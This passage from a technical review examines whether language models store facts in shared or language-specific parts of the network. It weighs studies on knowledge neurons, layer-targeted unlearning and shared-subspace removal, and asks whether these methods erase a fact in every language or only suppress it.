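Patching and the lens agree, so the English signal is hard to dismiss as an artefact. The evidence that the model defaults to English is less direct. Patching shows that the output language is settled earlier when it is English than when it is Russian, but not that the model starts out in English when the output is Russian. The evidence for that comes mainly from the lens, and the lens examples were translations from English, so some of the English signal could come from the source text.

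Even if the English default is real, the signal behind it seems to set the output language rather than carry a translation of the question. An English translation would differ from sentence to sentence, but an average over many sentences produced the switch just as well. The content that arrives a layer later need not be in English. The experiments changed only the last token, so they don't show whether the model translates at an earlier position, such as the name of the country. They also tested translation and reading, where the prompt supplies the content, not recall of facts.

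### Shared middle layers without English

If the shared representations in the middle layers depended on English as an intermediate language, a model that had never read English should lack them. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2026). They trained small 12-layer models, similar to GPT-2, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20 to 90 per cent of the text. They then analysed each model with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the output of the feed-forward layers using a small number of active features at a time. A feature detected in one layer can contribute to any later layer, so researchers can follow its influence through the network.

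For each feature, they counted how many text sequences activated it in each language. If *p*(*l*) is the share of those sequences that are in language *l*, the feature's multilingual score is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*l*) log *p*(*l*)

scaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature active in one language scores 0, one equally active in two of the five scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1. Average scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output, whatever the share of English. Llama-3.2-1B had the same three phases, but a model with only four layers did not.

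The researchers then trained a model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its scores rose and fell in the same way and peaked at layers 5 and 6. Shared middle layers therefore don't require English, or any dominant language. But where English was present, increasing its share of the training text raised the overlap between English features and those of other languages from 77 to 84 per cent.

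These models have about 178 million parameters, and larger ones may work differently. The score counts a feature as active in a 16-token sequence if it responds to even one token, so some features may score as multilingual because they respond to punctuation or names. Evidence from a model without English also doesn't establish how a mainly English model works, since the latter could have learned to rely on English.

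Patching has a similar limitation. The averaging experiment on "book" by Dumas and colleagues doesn't show that the common representation is neutral, even though none of the prompts contained English. If Llama 2 had first turned the words from all five input languages into English, the average would have been an English representation, and patching it in would have worked too.

Aya-23 is a useful comparison because its training was more balanced across languages than Llama's. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to it while it translated words between 13 languages. When it translated from English into Chinese, several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese. In Llama 3.1-8B, English was dominant until the last layers, and in a Llama 2 model with further training on Chinese, Chinese was dominant through most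 of the network. Here too, the latent language followed the training text. But English still had the highest probability in Aya-23's intermediate layers, and Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that some Japanese and Chinese words in their data probably share tokens. The logit lens also depends on the vocabulary, so the study's results do too.

### Features that recur but do little

A feature that is active in many languages may still have no effect in any of them. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this for features that seem to start a translation. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an internal state into features much as transcoders do for feed-forward output. They looked for features active in all four of these settings: English to Chinese with English instructions, Chinese to English with Chinese instructions, and Chinese to Japanese with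 instructions in either language. They found 22 in Gemma 2 and also 22 in Gemma 3.

The researchers then doubled each feature's activity or set it to zero, and measured the change in translation quality. If a feature starts translation, doubling it should improve quality and zeroing it should reduce quality. Only one feature in each model had both effects consistently. In Gemma 2, doubling this feature raised quality by 1.0 to 7.5 points in all 23 language combinations tested, and zeroing it lowered quality in all of them. This held even for Chinese-to-Japanese translation with Chinese instructions, where the prompt contained no English. Doubling the feature raised quality there by 5.2 points, and zeroing it lowered quality by 4.0. Doubling Gemma 3's feature had weaker effects, but still improved translation in nearly every combination.

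The other 21 features in each model had small or inconsistent effects. Some may still contribute, because the experiment changed only one feature at a time, so other parts of the network could have compensated. But a feature's presence in every setting does not establish that it has a role in translation. The same caution applies to the multilingual features in the transcoder study and to any neuron that is active for one fact in several languages. The two features that passed the test show that a model can use one mechanism across languages without English in the prompt, though this mechanism starts a task rather than storing a fact.

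### Removing a fact through English alone

If a model translated every question into English before recalling a fact, English examples would be enough to remove the fact in every language, as long as the method changed the recall and not just the English answer. The editing results are evidence against such translation, because almost none of the change from English ROME edits in Llama-3.1-8B carried over to Urdu questions. If the model had translated the Urdu questions into English, they should have produced nearly the same activity at the edited layer as the English ones. ROME is sensitive to small differences, so the result isn't decisive, but it is hard to reconcile with literal translation.

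If the shared representation merely lies close to English, the outcome depends on which part of the state or weights the method changes. Training on English questions can make the English answer less likely by altering either the shared part or the part specific to English, and either change satisfies the training objective. Targeting the shared part directly looks more promising. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) removed the subspace of the weights that all its languages shared, and the effect was nearly uniform across languages. Each language also had a smaller part of its own that still contributed to facts, so some support for an answer could survive this removal.

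If the model's output defaults to English, removal could spread to other languages in another way. In Gemma-3-4B, the switch to English comes at layer 16, and most other target languages emerge around layer 24. If English training taught the model to refuse somewhere between those layers, Russian and Chinese questions might also trigger the refusal, whereas a refusal that formed later would probably stay in English. This conjecture could help explain why unlearning in English transferred comparatively well in the experiments on invented authors. In both cases, the fact could remain in the weights.

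If the English in the middle layers comes from the lens, it is not evidence for or against a removal carrying over to other languages. BLOOM has similar states for translations without any clear latent language, and a model could show English words at every middle layer while recalling the fact through different neurons for each language. A direct test would be to cancel the English component of the middle layers while the model answers an Urdu question about Canada's capital. If the model still produced the Urdu for "Ottawa", recall would not depend on that component, and removing the fact for English questions might not remove it for Urdu ones.

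## Whether some neurons hold a fact for every language

If a model used the same few neurons to recall Canada's capital in every language, a developer could remove the fact from all the languages at once by silencing those neurons. Several studies report finding such neurons. How much evidence their results provide about removal depends on how the researchers chose the neurons and what they compared them with.

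### How a neuron gets its score

A knowledge neuron's score estimates how much its activity contributes to the right answer. Chen and colleagues calculate it with integrated gradients, a general method for dividing a network's output among its parts. Take the prompt "The capital of Canada is". The calculation needs two values for each neuron: its activity *a* on this prompt, and a baseline *b* that stands for the absence of useful information. It moves the neuron from *b* to *a* in small steps. At each step it computes the slope of *P*, the probability of "Ottawa", which is how fast *P* rises as the neuron's activity rises. The score is the average slope times the distance covered:

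score = (*a* − *b*) × ∫₀¹ *P*′(*b* + *t*(*a* − *b*)) d*t*

The slope at *a* alone could understate a neuron's effect, because the slope is almost zero once the neuron has pushed the probability close to 1. If only this neuron changes, the score is the difference in *P* between its baseline and actual values. For example, a neuron that raises the probability of "Ottawa" from 0.20 at its baseline to 0.50 at its actual value scores 0.30.

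Earlier work used zero as the baseline, but a neuron at zero can still carry information. Chen and colleagues instead replace one word of the prompt at a time with a placeholder and use the neuron's activity on the altered prompt as the baseline. They add up the neuron's scores for all the words and divide by the total for the layer.

Scores are much higher in some languages than in others, so each language gets its own cut-off, set at a chosen fraction of the highest score in that language. A neuron counts as shared only if it passes the cut-off in every language. The table shows an example with invented scores and a fraction of 0.2.

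| Language | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Cut-off | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 | A and B |
| Chinese | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.01 | A and C |

Only neuron A is on both lists. If the English cut-off of 0.06 applied to both languages, no Chinese neuron would qualify, so the shared set would be empty. The size of the shared set therefore depends partly on the fractions the researchers choose.

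### Two languages in two older models

In 2023, Chen and colleagues applied this method to m-BERT and m-GPT using facts in English and Chinese, so "all languages" in their results means those two. Most of the shared neurons were in the last one or two layers.

To test the neurons, they suppressed or enhanced them. Their success rate divides the average change in the probability of the right answer for the target fact by the change for an unrelated fact, and adds the results for the two operations:

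success rate = (target change / unrelated change when suppressing) + (target change / unrelated change when enhancing)

An edit that affected every fact equally would score 1 + 1 = 2, so 2 is the baseline. The researchers compared changing the shared neurons, changing the neurons found in the other language, and changing each language's neurons in turn.

| Facts tested in | Model | Shared neurons | Other language's neurons | Both languages in turn |
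|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | m-BERT | 7.175 | 2.292 | 4.092 |
| Chinese | m-GPT | 8.868 | 2.350 | 3.654 |
| English | m-BERT | 2.359 | 2.139 | 3.800 |
| English | m-GPT | 2.542 | 2.400 | 4.285 |

In Chinese, editing the shared neurons worked far better than either alternative. Chen and colleagues conclude that editing each language separately takes more computation and may still work less well, possibly because the edits interfere with each other. In English, however, editing both languages in turn clearly beat editing the shared neurons, which scored 2.359 and 2.542, not far above the level of an edit with no specificity.

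English knowledge neurons scored low on Chinese facts, affecting them barely more than unrelated facts, which fits the small overlap that Zhao and colleagues found between languages in m-BERT. But the scores are ratios, so they don't show the size of an effect. A fall of 3 percentage points on the target fact and 1 on the unrelated fact gives the same ratio as falls of 60 and 20, so even a score of 8.868 doesn't show that the model stopped giving the answer.

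### Neurons that back each other up

Chen and colleagues also found groups of neurons that can stand in for one another. They call these neurons "degenerate", a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job. Suppose a fact's knowledge neurons include two such sets, A and B. Silencing either set alone hardly changes the probability of the answer, but silencing both makes it drop sharply. A may also support some facts that B does not, so the sets are not simply spares.

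Checking every combination of neurons would take far too long, so the researchers searched only for pairs. They first silenced each neuron alone and kept those whose removal made little difference, then silenced the remaining neurons two at a time and looked for a large drop in performance. This search probably misses many backups. It can't find a group in which any one of three neurons is enough. It also starts from neurons with high scores, and a neuron with a perfect backup should score close to zero, since the model can still give the answer without it.

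Backups make it harder to remove a fact at one site. If a developer silences only set A, the model still answers "Ottawa". Looking for neurons that all languages share makes this problem worse, because the method discards any neuron that passes the cut-off in only some languages. If A is shared and B responds only to Urdu questions, the method misses B, and the model still answers correctly in Urdu after A is silenced.

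If the model still answered in Urdu after the removal, however, that would not prove that Urdu has its own copy of the fact, because a backup could serve every language. Chen and colleagues found the same kind of pairs in the monolingual models BERT and GPT-2, so backups don't arise only from learning a fact in several languages.

### Seven languages and rephrased questions

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), an overlapping group of researchers, later extended the work in *One Mind, Many Tongues*. They point out that a model may answer one phrasing of a question and fail on another, so scores from a single phrasing are unreliable. They built a benchmark of 7,849 facts covering eight relations, in English, French, Chinese, Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean. Each fact has several phrasings per language, written with the help of Claude 3 Opus, giving more than 170,000 questions.

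Their method, MATRICE, replaces the strict overlap between lists with a score that rewards consistency. For each neuron and language, it takes the average score across phrasings and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation:

language score = α₁ × mean − α₂ × standard deviation

It then rescales these scores and applies the same kind of formula across languages. A neuron ranks high if it matters for the fact in every language and under every phrasing. As the paper writes it, the rescaling sets each neuron's lowest language score to 0 and its highest to 1, so a neuron whose scores were all a hundred times smaller would get the same rescaled scores. This looks odd and may be a slip of notation.

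Cao and colleagues tested m-BERT, mGPT, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, and again found many of the shared neurons in the last few layers. Silencing these neurons lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling their activity raised it, and both effects were more consistent than with the neurons found by Chen's method. Chen's method probably does worse because it requires a neuron to pass in every language. If each added language removed 40 per cent of the remaining neurons, a list of 50 from the first language would shrink to about two by the seventh.

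They also tried the simplest form of localized removal, erasing facts by setting the weights of the chosen neurons to zero. In the table, reliability is the percentage of target facts for which the erasure worked, averaged over the seven languages. Locality is the percentage of unrelated questions to which the model gave the same answer as before.

| Model | Reliability, random neurons | Reliability, Chen's method | Reliability, MATRICE | Locality, MATRICE |
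|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 34.16 | 42.04 | 57.05 | 8.46 |
| LLaMA2 | 38.51 | 47.40 | 64.32 | 9.54 |
| LLaMA3 | 40.85 | 50.29 | 68.23 | 10.12 |
| m-BERT | 29.13 | 35.86 | 48.66 | 7.22 |

The choice of neurons clearly matters. In LLaMA3, MATRICE scored about 27 points higher than the same number of random neurons, and it did better than random in all seven languages. But the last column shows that LLaMA3 kept its old answer on only about one unrelated question in ten, so the erasure seems to have changed a larger share of unrelated answers than of targeted ones. Erasing random neurons changed slightly more unrelated answers. Cao and colleagues explain that reaching several languages at once means editing a relatively large number of neurons, which harms other facts. Because the erasure changed so many unrelated answers, it is only weak evidence that these neurons hold one particular fact.

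There is also reason for some caution about the exact values. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced facts instead of erasing them. In three of the four models, the average reliability of Chen's method was identical to two decimal places in both experiments, which is very unlikely to happen by chance given that the figures for individual languages differed.

Doubling the neurons' activity also led the models to answer correctly some questions they had got wrong. For one relation in Finnish, LLaMA3 went from no correct answers to 45 per cent. This could be because the model had stored the facts but failed to use them when asked in Finnish, or because of how the neurons were chosen. The scoring method uses the right answer to find neurons that make that word more likely, so amplifying them would tend to produce the word even if the model had never learned the fact.

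### When random neurons do almost as well

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons*, use a looser definition. They count how often each neuron's activation is positive while a model reads factual sentences, then keep the neurons with high counts in every language. In a preliminary analysis of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, they used about 100,000 English sentences on 34 relations and machine translations of them into Chinese. The shared neurons were most numerous in the last layer and in the middle layers, where they peaked at layer 12 of 32 in Llama and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen. The middle-layer peaks probably reflect the method, since counting finds neurons that are active during factual sentences, while integrated gradients favour neurons that make a particular answer word more likely, many of which are close to the output.

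Their editing method works on one fact at a time. It finds the neurons that respond to paraphrases of the question in every language, then learns a single adjustment to their activity that makes the model give the new answer in all of those languages. The system stores the adjustment in a cache outside the model and applies it when a question contains the subject's name. Because the weights never change, the method suppresses the old answer rather than removing it, and emptying the cache would bring it back.

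The method edits facts well. On an English and Chinese benchmark with Llama, its average score was 74.91, compared with 67.40 for the next best method. When it made edits in 12 languages at once, it scored 71.00 on a stricter measure, compared with 52.24 for the next best method. Part of the advantage comes from the cache, which gives it a perfect score for keeping answers to unrelated questions unchanged.

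The control experiments are better evidence about storage. In the same layers, adjusting an equal number of random neurons scored 74.69 and adjusting every neuron scored 74.85, so selecting the shared neurons made almost no difference. One reason is that the best setting selects 67.9 per cent of the neurons in each edited layer, so a random selection of that size would contain about two-thirds of the same neurons. With stricter selection, the score fell to 70.25 at 5.0 per cent of neurons and 50.56 at 1.6 per cent. A comparison with random neurons would be more informative at those sizes, because the two selections would overlap little.

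The choice of layer mattered much more. Editing only layer 12 scored 73.35, while editing only the last layer scored 33.43, although the last layer also has many shared neurons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that last-layer neurons are tied to particular output words, so one adjustment can't produce the answer in every language. Their results support using middle layers to insert an answer for several languages, but are poor evidence that an identifiable set of neurons held the old answer.

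*Sharing Matters* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2024) makes a fixed set of neurons look even less likely. The study gave BLOOMZ-7B the same question in each of ten languages and sorted its neurons by whether they were active at the last token in all ten languages, some, one or none. The task that asked for the capitals of countries used fewer of the neurons active in all ten languages than the other tasks did, and more of those active in only some or one. Language families did not explain which languages shared neurons. In the upper layers, German shared about as many with Chinese as with French.

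Almost no neuron stayed in the same category from one question to the next. A neuron could be active in every language when the question was about Canada's capital but in only a few when it was about Kenya's. This doesn't rule out neurons that all languages share for a particular fact, but a developer would have to find them separately for each fact.

Wang and colleagues also silenced each category of neurons. In one task, the model read a made-up fact in English and answered a question about it in one of the languages. Silencing the neurons active in all languages, only 8.69 per cent of the total, cut accuracy from 96.2 to 11.0 per cent in English and from 55.1 to 4.9 in German. Silencing a random 25 per cent of neurons left English at 91.5 and German at 46.8. The neurons active in all languages are therefore important, but probably not because they store facts, since the prompt supplied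 the fact. In another task, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Silencing the same neurons cut German accuracy to 3.5 per cent. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33, so the model had apparently lost the ability to give a valid answer.

### Neurons that affect the output language

Some neurons are active mainly in one language. To find them, Tang and colleagues measure how often each neuron is active in text from each language, scale these frequencies to add up to 1, and compute their entropy. The transcoder study also used entropy for its multilingual score, but Tang and colleagues look for low values, because a neuron active only in Urdu text has an entropy of 0. Kojima and colleagues showed that changing a small set of such neurons can control which language a model writes in.

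These neurons make it harder to test whether a fact has been removed. Silencing a set that a model needs to write Urdu might stop it from naming Ottawa in Urdu but leave it able to answer an Urdu question in English.

If language-specific neurons also controlled access to what a model has learned, activating them might help it use English training in other languages. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on a task in English, then tested them in other languages with the target language's neurons set to zero or to typical, high or low values calculated from Wikipedia text.

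The models did not improve consistently. On a sentence-reasoning task, setting Llama's language-specific neurons to their average activity changed accuracy from 70.0 to 70.4 per cent in Urdu, from 75.0 to 75.2 in Hindi and from 80.5 to 79.5 in Vietnamese. Results on a reading task were erratic. The same intervention cut exact matches in Chinese from 56 to 10 per cent, but raised them to 61 when applied to neurons chosen by another method. Training only the language-specific neurons didn't help either, and training random neurons gave similar results.

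Mondal and colleagues think the neurons have several roles, so overwriting their activity also destroys information that the task needs. Setting this activity to zero made the models noticeably worse at predicting text in the target language, often without a comparable drop in task accuracy. This supports a distinction between producing a language and using knowledge in it. However, the tasks tested reasoning and reading, so the results don't show whether some of these neurons also help recall facts in their language.

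### Whether a successful edit shows where a fact is

The argument for knowledge neurons follows a common pattern, in which a method picks out a site, a change there alters the answer, and researchers conclude that the site holds the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether picking out a site is connected to changing the answer there. For 652 facts that GPT-J, an English model, answered correctly, they used causal tracing to measure how much each layer's feed-forward states contributed to the answer. They then edited each fact at different layers with ROME, the rank-one method.

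Edits did not work best at the layers with the strongest traces, although they should if a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, stronger traces went with slightly less successful edits (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. ROME succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time at every layer tested except the last, including layers where the traces suggested that the fact was elsewhere.

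With success that high, tracing had little variation left to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other editing methods and other goals, including erasure, which they defined as making the true answer as unlikely as possible. Across all combinations, tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 per cent of the variation. They suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, so a strong enough edit at one layer can override what others contribute. An edited layer could then block a fact that the rest of the network still supports.

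Their result shows that changing a model's answer by altering one site is weak evidence that the fact is stored there, unless changes elsewhere work less well. They tested layers rather than individual neurons, and only with English prompts, so the result doesn't show that the neurons Chen and colleagues found are unimportant.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that comparing chosen sites with random ones can mislead. They studied truthfulness rather than facts, and they edited attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. An existing method had identified 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B as carrying truthfulness. With that method's own edits, the chosen heads did much better than random sets of 16, which looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in them. The researchers then used training to find the best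 possible edit for each set. The chosen heads now did about as well as training the whole model, but so did many of the random sets. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of them did as well as training the whole model.

The original comparison had favoured the chosen heads because the method used the same measurements to select the heads and to design the edits. Cao and colleagues' experiments are open to a similar objection. Setting random neurons to zero is a fair control for whether MATRICE finds influential neurons. But to show that only those neurons hold the fact, the best available edit to other neurons would have to fail. Zhang and colleagues trained an adjustment for random neurons, and it worked nearly as well as the one for the neurons they had chosen.

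### Facts or patterns of wording

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) question whether knowledge neurons hold knowledge. They used the same kind of scoring to look for neurons behind the English grammar rule that singular nouns take "this" or "that" and plural nouns take "these" or "those". In BERT, one neuron appeared for nearly all the singular cases and another for all the plural ones. These neurons were in the same upper layers as the knowledge neurons for facts and were as easy to isolate.

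Silencing the plural neuron made words such as "both" and "several" less likely before plural nouns. It also affected "scattered", which has no grammatical number but often appears with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store "token expression patterns" (which words tend to go together), and that the rest of the model still determines the final choice. Silencing the neurons changed at most 5.2 per cent of the model's grammatical choices. For facts, they cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the data.

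This criticism matters less for removal, because a developer who wants a model to stop naming Ottawa doesn't need to settle what counts as knowledge. A neuron that supports a habit of wording could still be a useful target. But if these neurons follow wording, the ones that English and French share may reflect shared spellings, such as "Ottawa" and "Canada", more than a shared fact.

Niu and colleagues found that ROME edits have a similar weakness. After they changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Ottawa" with "is the capital of Canada". The edit changes what the model retrieves for "Canada", and a sentence that begins with "Ottawa" relies on a different association. In larger tests on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2, more than 96 per cent of edits worked on the original wording, but far fewer worked on the reversed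 sentence or on a synonym.

They agree with Hase and colleagues about the limits of causal tracing, but disagree with the suggestion that understanding a model's mechanism may not help much in changing it. In their view, these methods fail because they change only feed-forward weights, and researchers should study the whole circuit that produces an answer, including attention. Whichever view is right, translating one question into more languages is not enough to test whether a fact has been removed. The model could fail to complete "The capital of Canada is" in every language tested and still write, in English, that Ottawa is the capital of Canada.

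## Whether changing the right layer or subspace removes a fact everywhere

If all languages draw on one shared store, a single change in the right part of the network should remove a fact from every language. In 2026 two teams tested this prediction more directly than the neuron studies had. One changed the weights of a single layer, and the other subtracted from the weights a subspace that several languages shared. Both report success across languages, but neither has shown that the weights no longer encode the facts.

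### How MUTE picks a layer

*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu, 2026) proposes MUTE (Multilingual Unlearning via Targeted Erasure). This method finds layers that represent a question and its translations similarly, then changes one of them and freezes all other layers.

It scores each layer on two measures. The first is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a set of questions in one language, the researchers record the state at the last token of each question and make a table *K* of how similar each state is to every other. They make a second table *L* from the translations. CKA measures how well the two tables match:

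CKA = HSIC(*K*, *L*) / √(HSIC(*K*, *K*) × HSIC(*L*, *L*))

HSIC is a standard measure of dependence between two such tables. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and is high if, for example, questions about acids resemble each other and differ from questions about gases in both languages.

The second measure, LRDS (Linguistic Regions Development Score), measures whether states cluster by language. It is the average similarity between states for different questions in the same language, minus the average for different questions in different languages. A value near zero means that states from the same language are about as similar as states from different languages.

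A layer qualifies if its CKA is above the model's average and its LRDS is at most *α* times the model's lowest. The researchers chose *α* separately for each model after looking at the curves. In Llama-3.1-8B, layers 8 to 23 qualify, which is half the network. For most experiments they used layer 9, the earliest qualifying layer where CKA is close to its peak.

CKA and LRDS can both give perfect scores even when the English and Hindi states have nothing in common. Suppose two questions have the English states (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) and the Hindi states (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The questions are equally unlike each other in both languages, so CKA is 1. Every similarity in the LRDS calculation is 0, so LRDS is 0, which is also a perfect score. A neuron tuned to the English states would not respond to the Hindi ones. Real middle layers are probably not this extreme, since Wu and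 colleagues found that translations have more similar states there than unrelated sentences do. But a good score on both measures doesn't guarantee that a change made with English examples will affect Hindi.

### One layer, seven languages

Li and colleagues used 203 high-school chemistry questions as the forget set, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and 2,000 history and law questions as the retain set. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on all of these questions in seven languages. They then tried to remove the chemistry using only English, Spanish and Portuguese examples, holding out German, French, Hindi and Italian.

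The researchers' main unlearning method, RMU, trains the chosen layer so that its states for chemistry questions move towards a fixed random vector, while its states for history and law stay close to their original values. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly after the researchers changed different layers.

| Layer changed | Chemistry, range over seven languages | History and law, English | History and law, German | History and law, Hindi | History and law, Italian |
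|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64–86 | 84 | 58 | 23 | 62 |
| 2 | 0–2 | 63 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0–2 | 75 | 35 | 6 | 37 |
| 9 | 0–2 | 77 | 49 | 20 | 61 |
| 16 | 0 | 79 | 56 | 24 | 59 |
| 30 | 65–86 | 84 | 58 | 23 | 62 |

Changing layer 2 removed the chemistry but badly damaged performance in the held-out languages, with German falling from 58 to 1 per cent on history and law. Changing layer 30 had almost no effect. Changing layer 9 or 16 gave the result expected from a shared store, with chemistry at 0 to 2 per cent in every language and most of the history and law intact. Layer 16 did slightly better on both counts, although the rule had picked layer 9. The result at layer 9 was much the same when the examples were in German, French and Italian instead.

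Training every layer worked less well. With gradient ascent on the same three source languages, an aggressive setting cut the chemistry score to about 1 per cent but also cut the average score for history and law from 59 to 20 per cent. A gentler setting preserved history and law but left chemistry at 56 per cent. Training on only Hindi examples cut the chemistry score from 64 to 2 per cent in Hindi and did not change it in any other language. This looks more like each language having its own copy of the facts than all of them sharing one.

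The single-layer result also contrasts with the rank-one edits by Verma and colleagues, who edited layer 20 of the same model. That layer is well inside the range that is suitable under MUTE's criteria, but the edits had little effect in Hindi. Choosing a layer where languages have similar representations is evidently not enough. A rank-one edit makes the smallest change that will alter one fact, whereas RMU retrains the layer on hundreds of questions in three languages and has to preserve only knowledge of history and law.

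### Where the rule for choosing a layer fails

MUTE's results were weaker in Qwen2.5-7B. The rule selected layers 19 to 24, and the researchers changed layer 19. Average chemistry accuracy over 12 languages fell from about 43 to 15.8 per cent, well above the untuned model's 6 per cent. Changing layer 12, which the rule had excluded, gave the best balance between removing chemistry knowledge and preserving other subjects. It lowered chemistry accuracy to about 2 per cent, and reduced accuracy on history and law by less than two points more than changing layer 19 did. Changing layer 23, which the rule had included, removed the least, leaving chemistry accuracy at about 34 per cent.

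In BLOOM, changing layer 5 reduced accuracy on chemistry questions to zero in all eight languages tested. But BLOOM had answered only about 14 per cent of them correctly after fine-tuning, so the drop was small.

The right layer also depends on the unlearning method. SimNPO, which trains the model to make the old answers less likely, removed all the chemistry from Llama at layer 9 and left the average for history and law almost unchanged, at 58.6 per cent. It did about as well at layer 3, where chemistry fell below 1 per cent and history and law stayed at 60 per cent. The collapse at layer 2 seems to come from combining early layers with RMU, because SimNPO caused little damage there. Li and colleagues instead attribute it to early layers holding basic language skills.

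A third method, SLUG, failed to keep the model usable. It makes one large change to a layer's attention weights instead of many small ones. At layer 9 it reduced every score to zero, including those for history and law. At layer 20 the chemistry score was 35 per cent, and history and law scored only 31 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest the method needs a stronger constraint to protect retained material.

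### Removal or disruption

There are several reasons to doubt Li and colleagues' conclusion that changing the right layer removes the knowledge instead of just suppressing the output.

Questions about a school subject like chemistry share a vocabulary and a style, so a layer could learn to detect them as a group and scramble its state whenever one appears. Removing the capital of Canada while leaving the capital of Australia intact would require a much more precise change. History and law are also very different from chemistry, so good scores on them don't show whether the model kept its knowledge of physics or biology.

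The scores themselves suggest that the method disrupts more than the model's knowledge of chemistry. Before any fine-tuning, Llama answered 12 per cent of the chemistry questions correctly in English. It answered 2 per cent correctly after the change to layer 9 and none after the change to layer 16. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score about 25 per cent. The untuned model probably scored lower because it often failed to answer in the expected form, which fine-tuning then taught it. A model that had lost only its chemistry could still guess in that form. A score near zero suggests that the model no longer gives usable answers to these questions, as might be expected when a method pushes its internal states towards random noise.

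Strong unlearning can do this kind of damage in other settings too. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, finds that strong forgetting is often unselective, with broad damage to a model's knowledge. In one case, a model that had unlearned material in Arabic scored 0.596 in Arabic on material it was meant to keep, but averaged 0.030 in the other languages. Similarly, at layer 2 of Llama, the source languages lost much less than the held-out ones.

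Li and colleagues' evidence from inside the model comes from the logit lens. On English chemistry questions, the lens gave the correct answer a probability of 23.0 per cent in the untuned model and 29.4 per cent in the model fine-tuned on the questions. After the change to layer 9, the probability fell to 1.5 per cent, again far below the untuned model's. The lens was a poor measure of the model's knowledge even before the change, since the fine-tuned model answered 86 per cent of the questions correctly but its lens probability was only six points above the untuned model's. Lee and colleagues found that the lens can also miss information that later layers still use.

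The strongest objection is that MUTE freezes every layer but one, so any chemistry stored in the other 31 layers of Llama is still there. Removal would be complete only if all the chemistry were in the layer that changed. But changing layer 9 alone stopped the correct answers, and so did changing layer 16 alone. The chemistry can't be entirely in layer 9 and entirely in layer 16, so at least one of these changes left some of it in the weights. Hase and colleagues found much the same with edits in English, which succeeded at almost any layer, regardless of where tracing located the fact.

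A recovery test could have addressed some of these doubts by retraining the model, or steering or patching its states, to see whether the chemistry knowledge came back. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports one.

### A subspace that languages share

*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, by Tyler Lizzo and Larry Heck, targets a part of the weights that can span more than one layer. The study removes 10 per cent of TOFU's invented authors. The best-performing method, the researchers' own UNLEARN, works in three steps.

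The first step finds the weight changes that encode the unwanted facts. UNLEARN trains a small added matrix in each layer on the forget set, with the other layers frozen. The result, *T*, has low rank, which means that it changes the weights in only a few directions. The second step protects related knowledge. If *v* is a direction for the forget set and the *u*'s are directions for material to keep, UNLEARN subtracts the overlap:

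*v*′ = *v* − Σ [(*v* · *u*) / (*u* · *u*)] *u*

For example, if *v* is (3, 4) and the only direction to keep is (1, 0), the overlap is (3, 0) and *v*′ is (0, 4). Subtracting *v*′ from the weights then leaves the protected direction alone. The last step rebuilds a matrix *T*′ from these cleaned directions and subtracts a blend of *T*′ and *T* from the original weights *W*:

*W*′ = *W* − *αT*′ − (1 − *α*)*T*

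A larger *α* protects more of the related knowledge, and a smaller one removes more.

Lizzo and Heck applied the same arithmetic to several languages. They computed the directions for the same facts in each language and found that the directions overlapped substantially. They treated the overlap as a shared subspace and the rest of each language's directions as specific to that language. When they removed the shared subspace, the model passed the test for forgetting in every language and kept most of its general ability, whereas removing the part specific to one language made it pass only in that language.

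The first result is good evidence against fully separate copies, at least for facts learned in brief fine-tuning. If Hindi had its own working copy, Hindi answers should have survived the loss of the shared part. The second result is harder to explain if shared and separate support simply add together. In the earlier table of invented numbers, English still had a support of 4 after losing its own part, more than enough to state the answer. In this experiment, losing either part was enough to lose the answer. This would happen if the parts worked in sequence, with the shared part retrieving the fact and the language's own part reading the question or wording the reply. Removing a language's own part would then suppress the answer in that language but leave the fact in place for the others.

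The researchers present both results in a chart, without a table of values. They also don't report what happens when they remove a random subspace of the same size. This kind of comparison changed the interpretation of the results in several of the neuron studies.

### What the threshold of 0.1 means

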